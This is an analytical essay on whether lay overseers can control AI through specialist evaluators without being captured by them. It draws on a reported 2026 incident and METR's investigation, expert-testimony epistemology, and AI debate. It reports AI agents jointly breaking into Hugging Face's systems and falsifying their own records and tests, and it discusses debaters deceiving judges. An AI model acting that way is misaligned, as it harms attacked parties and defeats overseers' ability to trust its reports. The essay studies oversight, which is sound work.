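# Can Lay People Oversee AI Through Specialist Interpreters Without Being Captured by Them?

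## Lay overseers, specialist interpreters and what capture means

Legislators, ministers, company boards, judges and voters all make decisions about advanced AI systems, but very few of them could examine one. They rely on specialists to test the systems and report their findings, much as courts have long relied on expert witnesses and investors on auditors. In all three cases, a person who cannot check the work usually cannot check the specialist either. People disagree about whether lay people can stay in charge of AI this way, or whether they only exchange dependence on the developer for dependence on the specialist.

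### A Senate hearing in September 2026

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee met to discuss attacks by AI agents, AI models that work through long tasks on computers with little supervision. The main example was from July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not attend, and Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

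The senators heard instead from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He told them that roughly 1,200 agents had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter called it critical that policymakers have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done.

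The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had proposed earlier and one OpenAI added. The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI described as an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of these terms. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

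The agreement did not cover two questions that a senator drafting a liability law would want answered: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already complained to OpenAI in a letter of 9 September, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only a single week. Capitol Releases (2026) reproduced questions that included whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. METR's account supports part of the complaint. The agreed window was 18 days, but nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from the final week. However, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the investigators back, the second time with a much fuller set of records to fill gaps they had pointed out. A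 senator could hardly work out alone how much the remaining limits mattered, because only OpenAI and the investigators were in a position to know.

### From the AI system to the decision

The senators stood at the end of a chain that runs from the AI system to its developer, then to an interpreter, and finally to a lay principal. A *lay principal* is a person or body with the authority to make decisions about an AI system but without the expertise to examine it. An *interpreter* is any specialist who examines the system and reports on it to a lay principal, whether an auditor, a government tester or a researcher who studies a model's internal workings. METR is an *evaluator*, an interpreter that tests AI models and the developer's safeguards.

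Information can be lost at every handover, and some was lost here. The agents tried to falsify their own records, and METR found small test falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. OpenAI chose which transcripts to supply, first about 285 and later an overlapping set of nearly 1,200. Three people could not read that much text, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Those agents ran largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The senators heard a summary of that public version.

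In another arrangement, external auditors are the interpreters and company directors are the lay principals. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

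*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress, all of which would give a regulator in the Commerce Department the final decision on dangerous models. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models from inside the companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for such organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Roughly three in four Californians had said in a spring survey that government should require tests of advanced models, but they too will learn the results only from the people who run the tests.

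### What meaningful control requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis of the California standards bill, opens with a quotation saying that audits let people make informed choices. Informed choice is a demanding standard, and a lay principal can fall short of it while appearing to be in charge. *Meaningful control* is the lay principal's ability to get the outcome it would choose if informed, even when the interpreters would prefer another. The last condition matters most, because a minister whose advisers happen to want what the minister would want gets good outcomes but would get bad ones if the advisers' preferences changed.

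Put this way, control is something one can test, at least in principle. Suppose that a regulator must approve or block a series of models, and that its evaluators would like to see every one of them released. Some of the models are too dangerous by the regulator's own standards and some are not. If the regulator approves them all, it has no control, although every signature is its own. If it blocks them all, it has no control either, because the facts make no difference to what it does. What counts is the gap between the two rates of blocking:

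control = (share of unacceptable models blocked) − (share of acceptable models blocked)

Suppose a hypothetical regulator blocks 80 of 100 unacceptable models and 30 of 100 acceptable ones. Its score is the difference, 50 percentage points. A more suspicious regulator that blocks 95 of the unacceptable models and 85 of the acceptable ones scores only 10, because it stops more unacceptable models mostly by blocking more models of both kinds. One would then repeat the test with evaluators who want every model stopped, since interpreters can be biased in that direction too. With real regulators, nobody can directly observe what an informed decision would have been. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the testimony themselves, so they know in advance which expert is wrong.

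Overseers can have control in this sense without understanding much about the system. Directors who cannot understand a transcript may still refuse to release a model until a second team, with a different funder, has repeated the tests. Understanding is also not enough to give someone control, since a member of the public who masters METR's findings still has no say in what OpenAI does next.

Formal power to make the final decision is not enough either. A Commerce Secretary who can block any model but hears only from evaluators in favour of release will probably follow their recommendation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found a similar gap among evaluators between taking part and having authority. In a joint testing exercise in 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data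 into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A legislator with a seat at a hearing, or a director with a vote on a release, can be in much the same position.

### Three routes to capture

*Capture* occurs when interpreters' reports serve their own interests or those of the examined party instead of the lay principal's. It can happen without any false statement. An interpreter can truthfully answer a conveniently narrow question, or put an awkward finding in an appendix, and the lay principal will still decide differently than it would have with the facts in view. The three main causes of capture are interest, dependence and shared outlook, which often occur together.

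Interest covers pay, jobs and funding. The six companies that made pledges to the White House will each hire their own auditor, and an auditor who expects to compete for next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws, has raised this worry about evaluators who sign contracts with the firms they test, asking what they are "avoiding saying" to keep the access and the contracts. METR tries to avoid this problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, but used it for the investigation itself.

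An interpreter who takes no money may still depend on the examined party for access. METR's investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were conscious their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. The study by Adan and colleagues offers some evidence that the problem is general. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access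 behind them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the finding concerns the conditions of the work rather than any slant in the results.

Shared outlook is harder to identify, because it needs neither payment nor threat. Interpreters and developers may have trained together, worked for the same employers and come to see the same risks as serious and the same practices as normal. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano's appointment came after the investigation had ended, and people in the industry told Curi that the field has always been small and that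 former developers are well suited to the work. Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the concern about what a close-knit group fails to notice. In an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards raised the same concern about embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company alongside its staff, calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

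None of these ties proves capture. METR told the public that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an attack and that some had tried to doctor their own records, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish. Interpreters also make honest mistakes. METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had helped to organise the others. The mistake benefited nobody, and the team corrected it after spending more time with the evidence.

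A wrong report looks the same to the lay principal whether it comes from honest error or capture, but the remedies differ. More data, more time and a second reader will reduce honest error. They do much less against capture if the second reader is paid by the same people, needs the same access or has the same friends. The best sign of capture is therefore that mistakes across many reports keep favoring whoever has something to give the interpreter. Seeing this pattern requires many comparable cases, which AI evaluation does not yet have.

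### Why the courtroom is the usual comparison

Courts are the most studied setting in which lay people rule on expert claims. Judges and jurors have long had to choose between experts whose claims they could not check, and psychologists and legal scholars have spent decades studying how well they do it. Some studies show mock jurors the same case with either sound or flawed testimony and compare the verdicts.

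In an ordinary American trial, each side finds and pays its own experts. Before an expert testifies, the judge may have to decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony, a task known as *gatekeeping*. The lawyer who hired the expert questions the expert first, and the other side's lawyer then cross-examines. That side may also call an *opposing expert*. The jurors, who usually know nothing about the field, may accept all, some or none of what an expert says. In a trial without a jury, a generalist judge decides both which experts may testify and which to believe.

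The parallel with AI is partial. Jurors are lay principals and expert witnesses are their interpreters, and people have worried that experts favour whoever pays them for as long as experts have been hired. But the senators in September had no gatekeeper to rule on METR's methods and no opposing expert who had examined the same transcripts.

### Four views and what divides them

Some people think that interpreters only move the trust problem, because a lay principal who could not judge the AI system is no better able to judge the specialist. Others think that lay judges can stay in charge without expertise, as long as competing experts have a reason to expose each other's mistakes in front of them. Some would set rules in advance for who may act as an interpreter, what methods they may use, who funds them and what they have a right to access. Others would have lay people rely less on specialists.

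Much of this disagreement is about facts. Can lay judges tell sound testimony from unsound, or do warnings and cross-examination only make them more sceptical of every expert? Does an opposing expert help them find the error, or do the two experts cancel each other out? Do judges who apply admissibility rules keep unreliable experts from the jury, and how strongly do experts favour the side that hired them? The answers from the courtroom must also hold for AI oversight, where one party usually owns the system and the records and controls who can enter the building.

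## The view that the trust problem only moves to the interpreters

In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer and later a federal judge, asked how jurors could decide between two experts whose experience was foreign to their own. Hand wrote that jurors are "incompetent for such a task" and that courts need experts only because of this incompetence. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, calls this the "expert dilemma" and says judges face it too, since a judge who screens experts before trial usually knows no more about their field than the jury does.

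The senators who heard METR's account of the Hugging Face attack needed METR because they could not have made sense of the agents' transcripts themselves. For the same reason, they could not tell whether METR had understood them correctly. On the pessimistic view, every lay person who relies on a specialist interpreter is in this position.

Hand's objection is incomplete as it stands, because people often recognise a good answer that they could never have produced, as a driver does when a mechanic gets the car to start. The pessimist must also show that lay people have no indirect way of identifying the good expert. The philosopher John Hardwig and the legal scholar Scott Brewer both tried to show this.

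### Experts who vouch for experts

Hardwig (1985, 1991) argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, finds two arguments for this in Hardwig's work. One is that a layperson who looks into an expert's competence generally has to ask other experts, and must eventually take somebody's word. The other concerns the division of labour. Some results in mathematics and physics are so complex that no single person knows all the reasons for believing them. Even specialists take much of their own field on trust, so lay people can hardly expect to do better. METR's investigators also relied on trust when they worked from transcripts that OpenAI had chosen and gave much of the reading to AI agents.

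On Hardwig's account, lay people can still gain knowledge by trusting experts. A minister who believes a sound evaluator may well come to know that a model is dangerous, but a minister who believes a captured evaluator has the same kind of reasons and feels just as sure. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, concludes that on this account people who gain knowledge by trusting the right experts are "lucky to trust well". A minister who depends on such luck does not have meaningful control.

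Brewer reached a similar result in 1998 by examining the signs a judge or juror might use instead of expertise. As Dillon (2018) recounts in *Expertise on Trial*, Brewer began from a principle of "intellectual due process", which holds that a verdict is legitimate only if the court did not reach its findings of scientific fact arbitrarily. Dillon gives the example of a court that tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red. It would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts.

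None of the signs satisfied Brewer. A persuasive manner has no particular connection with good grounds. Self-contradiction would be a warning, but lay people notice only a small share of experts' errors in reasoning and will probably miss mistakes in complex statistics. Credentials and professional reputation look more promising, but they come from other experts, so one must ask who vouches for those experts, and so on without end. Dillon thinks this regress does less harm in practice than the fact that opposing experts often have about equally strong credentials. Brewer concluded that when they do, and both are sincere, a layperson will on average choose no better than "by tossing a coin".

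Brewer proposed giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training. Hand had also thought that only a tribunal of specialists could be competent. Dillon objects that no judge can master every science that comes before a court. A regulator that deals only with AI avoids this objection because it can hire people who understand the systems. But legislators and voters would still have to decide whether to leave that regulator in charge, and would face Hand's question about it.

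### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, made the best-known attempt to solve this problem. He called it the *novice/expert problem* and asked how someone without expertise can justifiably decide which expert to believe. He accepted that novices cannot rely on their own opinions about the subject. But a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight, and Goldman looked for comparable evidence about experts. He listed five possible sources: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

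Many expert claims are "esoteric", meaning that outsiders cannot check them. METR's count of falsified tests is esoteric in this sense, although any senator can understand it. Listeners can still notice when one expert answers every objection and a rival leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, but warns that smooth replies may only show good coaching. Levy is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts also debate well. In AI evaluation there is often no debate to watch, because nobody outside the company and its chosen investigators has seen the evidence. Saks points out that when one side has much easier access to a kind of expert, the lack of disagreement makes it seem that there is nothing to dispute.

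Agreement by other experts can mislead too. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. To see why, let T stand for a claim's being true, F for its being false, and X and Y for two experts' believing it. The weight of their joint opinion is

P(X and Y | T) / P(X and Y | F) = [P(X | T) / P(X | F)] × [P(Y | X and T) / P(Y | X and F)]

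The first bracket on the right is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. This holds whether Y follows X in 80% of cases or in 40%.

A second team could endorse METR's report after reading the same transcripts with the help of the same AI model. That team might catch mistakes in METR's reasoning, but it would probably miss whatever OpenAI's selection or the model had left out. Levy adds that how much scientists should rely on each other varies between fields, so only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much.

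Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and accreditation, have the same weakness, since Goldman treats them as a form of agreement. Saks recalls that arson investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen supposed signs of arson, until tests showed that the signs could not distinguish arson from accident. An investigator with excellent credentials would have made the same mistake as the colleagues who granted those credentials. A company board will be able to use California's new registry to see which AI evaluators the state recognises, but the board will then depend on whoever sets the requirements for recognition.

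Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Only specialists could say in 2001 whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. Once some experts have proved reliable in this way, lay people have a reason to give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend, so the regress can stop with the proven experts.

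Lay people can easily check some of an AI evaluator's predictions. If an evaluator says that a model cannot break into a company's network and the model then does so, everyone can see the mistake. An assurance that a model is safe takes much longer to test. If each dangerous model had a one-in-twenty chance of causing visible harm in its first year, and an evaluator wrongly cleared ten of them, there would still be about a 60% chance that none caused visible harm that year. And if a regulator blocks a model on an evaluator's advice, nobody finds out what the model would have done. Levy similarly points out that working brakes show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

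An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of cancer-drug studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A director can ask who pays an evaluator, and it should count in METR's favour that it refuses payment from the companies it assesses. But Levy observes that each side in a dispute can usually accuse the other of having incentives, since researchers also want grants and prestige. Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the experts a novice consults for confirmation will have it too.

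### Experts who care about the outcome

Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, describes an *interested expert* as someone who knows far more than most people about some question, but also has values or preferences about it that differ from the wider public's and that others may reasonably reject. Guerrero's examples include a lung specialist who has spent years treating cancer patients and campaigns for stricter control of cigarettes, and a biochemist at a company that develops genetically modified crops, who comes to think them vital for reducing hunger and campaigns to have them permitted. Guerrero distinguishes narrow interests, such as one's own wealth or one's family's health, from broad interests in the good of other people or of animals. Questions about money will often miss this kind of bias, because broad interests do not appear in a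 list of funders.

Many AI evaluators plausibly fit the description. Some probably took up the work because they already feared advanced AI, and others may have come to fear it, or stopped fearing it, because of what they saw in testing. Guerrero describes both routes. Tests can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but not how much risk a country should accept in exchange for the model's benefits. An evaluator who reports that a model is too dangerous to release is judging both, and a minister may not notice having left the second judgment to the evaluator. This can amount to capture, even if the evaluator is honest and unpaid.

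Guerrero does not think we should listen only to disinterested people, because on some subjects none of them may know enough. For example, the people who best understand how to regulate medicine are mostly doctors. In his view, the problem is worst when everyone with the relevant knowledge has a stake in the outcome and their interests all favor the same conclusion. A minister could then get the same advice from ten evaluators and still not know how much of it was based on the evidence.

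### Levy's case for giving up

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. His argument starts from *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. Trespassers are generally unreliable, despite their training. A novice who decides whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether funding has distorted a result, is doing the same thing with less preparation. If experts disagree honestly, the novice has to settle a question that the experts cannot. Dishonest experts will have taken care to look trustworthy, for example by recruiting scientists with excellent credentials.

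Levy grants that people use the kinds of evidence Goldman listed, often reasonably, but he thinks they use it to extend trust they already have and cannot use it to find out whether that trust was well placed. The same reasoning leads someone who trusts universities to believe a professor and someone who distrusts them to discount what the professor says. Likewise, a legislator who trusts AI developers may be reassured that an evaluator used to work for one, while a colleague who distrusts them may be alarmed. Levy proposes changing the surroundings so that signs of trustworthiness more closely match actual trustworthiness, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

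Levy's evidence comes mostly from long-running disputes, such as those over climate change and Covid-19. By his own account, these are the disputes that the ordinary signs of a trustworthy expert failed to settle. Where the signs work, people stop arguing, so those cases are easy to overlook. A board choosing its first AI auditor is not in a long-running dispute, and asking about credentials and funding may rule out some bad candidates. Levy's argument is strongest where someone has a motive to imitate a good evaluator, which is likely when large contracts are at stake.

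### The regress in numbers

Some hypothetical figures show how much an imperfect check is worth. Suppose that 70% of the available interpreters are sound. A regulator's lay staff look into their credentials, funding and past reports, and this check passes 80% of the sound interpreters but also 60% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 interpreters, 560 sound and 180 unsound ones pass, so the probability that an interpreter who has passed is sound is

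560 / (560 + 180) ≈ 0.76

The regulator might then run a second check with the same pass rates. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

| Interpreters remaining | Sound | Unsound | Probability of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |
| After one check | 560 | 180 | 0.76 |
| After a second, independent check | 448 | 108 | 0.81 |
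| After a second check that repeats the first one's errors | 560 | 180 | 0.76 |

The last row repeats Goldman's guru case. Even if the checks were fully independent, an interpreter would have to pass eight in a row before the probability exceeded 0.95. Few regulators could think of eight ways to check an evaluator that all draw on different sources.

A regulator might do better to hire a specialist to review the interpreter's work. Suppose a sound reviewer passes 95% of sound interpreters and only 10% of unsound ones. If the regulator were certain the reviewer was sound, a pass would raise the probability that the interpreter is sound from 0.70 to 0.96. But if the reviewer has only a 0.7 probability of being sound, independent of whether the interpreter is, and an unsound reviewer passes everybody, a pass raises it only to 0.86. Putting the reviewer through the lay check first brings it to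 0.88. Expert review therefore remains useful despite the regress, but doubt about the reviewer removes a good part of its value, and checking the reviewer recovers only a little.

The regulator needs a separate reason to start at 0.7. A regulator that started at 0.3 would reach only 0.36 after one lay check, and the check could not show which starting point was right. This calculation illustrates Levy's point about extending trust. The regulator also has to know the pass rates. If unsound interpreters had learned to pass 80% of the time, as sound ones do, the check would provide no evidence of soundness, but a regulator that still believed the old rates would raise its confidence by six percentage points.

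### Justified trust without first-hand checking

The main reply to the pessimists is that they ask for more than justified trust requires. Goldman argued against Hardwig that lay people who lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended democracy on similar grounds, arguing that citizens can judge scientists' reliability without judging the science. One of her criteria, as Levy describes them, is a "hierarchy of expertise", in which a doctorate outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who only holds a doctorate, and the winners of major grants and awards rank higher still. Another is epistemic responsibility, which includes how well experts answer their rivals. Anderson thought that "a simple Google search" would turn up the credentials. When people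 misjudge experts, she mainly blamed pressures that discourage them from applying such criteria, not an inability to apply them.

A company director could apply some of this to an AI evaluator in an afternoon, by checking whether the evaluator publishes its methods and has replied to its critics. The director would probably catch a charlatan this way, but would not learn whether a developer had supplied representative transcripts. Anderson's hierarchy also works best in an old and open field, where the people who award degrees and prizes have had time to learn which methods work. AI evaluation is new, and much of its evidence is private.

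Ward suggests a more cautious kind of trust, which gives experts weak rather than strong authority. Strong authority means adopting the expert's belief, while weak authority means treating it as one piece of evidence, whose weight depends on how much one knows about the expert's reliability. He illustrates the danger of strong authority with *R v Dallagher*, an English murder case. A witness told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that marks on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear, and the judge said that jurors who were sure the evidence was correct could convict on it alone. Ward can find no basis for such certainty, because the technique was so new. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and prosecutors dropped the charges after DNA from the marks turned out not to be the defendant's. A juror who knew nothing about ears could still have asked how often anyone had tested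 such matches.

A minister can ask the same thing about a safety test, and can believe the result only as far as the answer allows. Trust of this kind is not blind, so Hardwig's claim was too strong. The pessimists are also wrong that the trust problem only moves, because it shrinks a little whenever a check passes more sound interpreters than unsound ones. Experiments on jurors can help measure how wide that gap is among real lay judges. But at 0.81, the interpreter still has almost a one-in-five chance of being unsound. That may be good enough for ordering more tests, but it is a poor basis for releasing a model that could do great harm. To be much surer, the lay principal needs checks that fail in different ways, perhaps from a rival with separate access to the system and something to gain from finding a mistake.

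## The view that competing experts keep lay judges in charge

Supporters of competition would have rival experts check each other's claims, so that the lay principal only has to see whose claims survive. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals finish the game and see who has the higher score.

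A committee that hears two AI evaluators hopes for something similar. Its success depends largely on whether the evaluators really compete with each other and whether the committee gets a result as clear as a score.

### What a single expert can credibly report

Economists usually start with one adviser. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows the facts, has slightly different goals from the person taking the advice, and can say anything without penalty. It shows that such an expert will reveal the truth only roughly.

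Suppose a minister has to set restrictions on a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete ban). Only an evaluator knows which level would suit the minister best, and the minister considers every level equally likely. The evaluator wants restrictions 0.1 stricter than the minister's best level. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level they want.

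If the best level is 0.5 and the minister believes whatever the evaluator says, the evaluator will say 0.6. A minister who expects this will subtract 0.1, but then the evaluator will say 0.7, and so on until the minister can learn nothing from exact figures. The evaluator can still credibly say whether the level is below or above 0.3. The minister then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65.

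To see why the dividing line falls at 0.3, call it x. An evaluator who finds that the best level is exactly x wants x + 0.1, and must like the minister's two possible responses equally. So x + 0.1 has to lie halfway between them:

x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.3

The evaluator prefers 0.15 to 0.65 when the level it finds is below 0.3, and prefers 0.65 when the level is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. If the line were at 0.5, an evaluator that found a level of 0.45 would want 0.55, so it would falsely report "above" to get 0.75 instead of 0.25.

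The minister's expected squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without any advice. An evaluator whose wishes were closer to the minister's could report in more detail. With a bias of 0.05, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, and the error would fall to about 0.016. An evaluator with a bias of 0.25 or more could say nothing useful.

The minister could also let the evaluator set the level. The result would always be 0.1 too strict, a squared error of only 0.01, so the minister does better here by delegating the decision than by keeping it. Keeping it is better when advisers want something very different from what the minister wants. With a bias of 0.3, the squared error from delegating would be 0.09, which is more than if the minister decided with no advice at all.

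### Adding an expert with the opposite bias

Krishna and Morgan asked in *A model of expertise* (2001) what happens when the decision maker hears two such experts, one after the other. In their model, consulting both always helps if the experts lean in opposite directions, but never helps if they lean the same way. For example, an evaluator who wants strict rules has little reason to correct a colleague who exaggerates in the same direction.

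A simple rule shows how this can work. Suppose a cautious evaluator wants restrictions 0.1 stricter than the minister would, and a permissive evaluator wants them 0.1 looser. The cautious evaluator names a figure. The minister adopts it unless the permissive evaluator asks for a cut of at least 0.2, in which case the minister grants the cut.

Suppose the best level is 0.5, but the cautious evaluator wants 0.6 and the permissive one wants 0.4. If the cautious evaluator honestly reports 0.5, the permissive one gains nothing from a cut to 0.3 or lower, so it accepts that figure. If the cautious evaluator reports 0.6, the permissive one asks for 0.4 and gets it. The cautious evaluator then ends up 0.2 away from the level it wanted, when the truth would have left it only 0.1 away. The minister never has to check either figure, because the permissive evaluator gains from a cut of 0.2 or more only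 when the cautious one has exaggerated.

The rule fails at the bottom of the scale, where there is no room for a cut of 0.2 and the cautious evaluator can credibly say only that the level is below 0.2. Even so, the minister's expected squared error falls from 0.031 to less than 0.001. Krishna and Morgan proved that hearing each expert once never brings full disclosure, but that a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

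These results show what competition can achieve under favourable conditions. The minister has to know which way each evaluator leans and by how much, since the threshold of 0.2 comes from the size of their biases. That is hard to find out about Guerrero's interested experts. Both evaluators must also know the right answer, and they must not agree privately on what to say. Even then, the helpful outcome is not guaranteed, because in models of this kind the minister may ignore both evaluators, who then have no reason to say anything informative.

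### When the judge can verify what the experts disclose

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's, in which experts can lie freely, with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For example, an evaluator might be able to hide a transcript but not forge one.

Milgrom and Roberts made this assumption in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They found that a sophisticated listener may not need competing experts. Suppose a developer publishes only some of its safety test results. A regulator who knows how many tests there were can assume that the model failed all the missing ones. The developer will then want to publish every test the model passed, and the regulator can infer that it failed the rest.

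Many legislators would not know how many tests there were, or would forget to ask. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can make up for this if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the developer publishes three tests that its model passed, a critic who has the full results will publish the seven it failed. Legislators who see all ten results will reach the right conclusion, even if they never suspected the developer of leaving any out.

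Competition does not always have this effect. Somebody who would gain from disclosing the missing evidence has to hold it, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI controlled the full records. The legislators also have to be able to verify what they receive. If the developer replies that the seven failed tests were badly designed, the legislators cannot check that claim, so the developer can say anything, like the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. This limit is serious because experts who agree about a test's results often disagree about what they mean.

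### Debate between AI systems

*AI debate* is meant to make competition work even when the experts are far more capable than the judge. In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks one winner, the system that said the most true and useful things. The systems learn by playing this game many times, usually as two copies of the same model so that neither is much stronger than the other. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

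In the proposal's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply raises something the judge had not thought of, and the debate stops when neither side expects to change the judge's mind again.

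This view depends on the claim that in a debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. But they give a theoretical reason for hope, which is that a short debate can settle a question with an enormous number of parts.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. The judge could never count them, but Bob can ask Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They split that half again, and after 30 splits a single number remains. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether that number is prime.

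Computer scientists describe this gain with classes of problems. A judge limited to fast calculations can solve the problems in the class P without help. The same judge can handle a larger class, NP, by checking solutions that someone else has found. The judge can handle PSPACE by judging debates between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges are not algorithms.

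The proposal also compares debate with legal argument. Unlike a lawyer, who has to defend the client's position, an AI debater may choose what to argue and can win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent has made ten other points. In both settings, someone has to show the judge the evidence. The proposal notes that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden.

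*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, asks whether lying is still harder in subjects where facts are not easily checked, and whether people can judge debaters much better than them at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues similarly worried that judges may believe whatever they already thought, and that a much stronger debater may tell lies the weaker one cannot refute. Rewarding both sides for seeming honest would not help, since they could then agree on a consistent lie. Experiments have begun to test some of these points, with some encouraging results.

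### Arguments too long for anyone to check

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a different problem, which appeared when people played the game themselves. In debates about physics questions, the dishonest debater, who had to defend a wrong answer, could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

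Their simplest example uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but no known method finds them quickly. A dishonest debater who denies that these factors exist can split the claim in two, saying that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. An honest debater who knows which step is wrong can lead the judge to it in ten rounds of halving the argument, but one who has to guess which half contains the error each round has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching it. When the honest debater has to guess, the judge will almost always end up looking at a correct step while one side insists that there is a mistake somewhere else. A dishonest debater could make the same accusation against a long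 and correct argument, and the judge would have no good way to tell the two cases apart.

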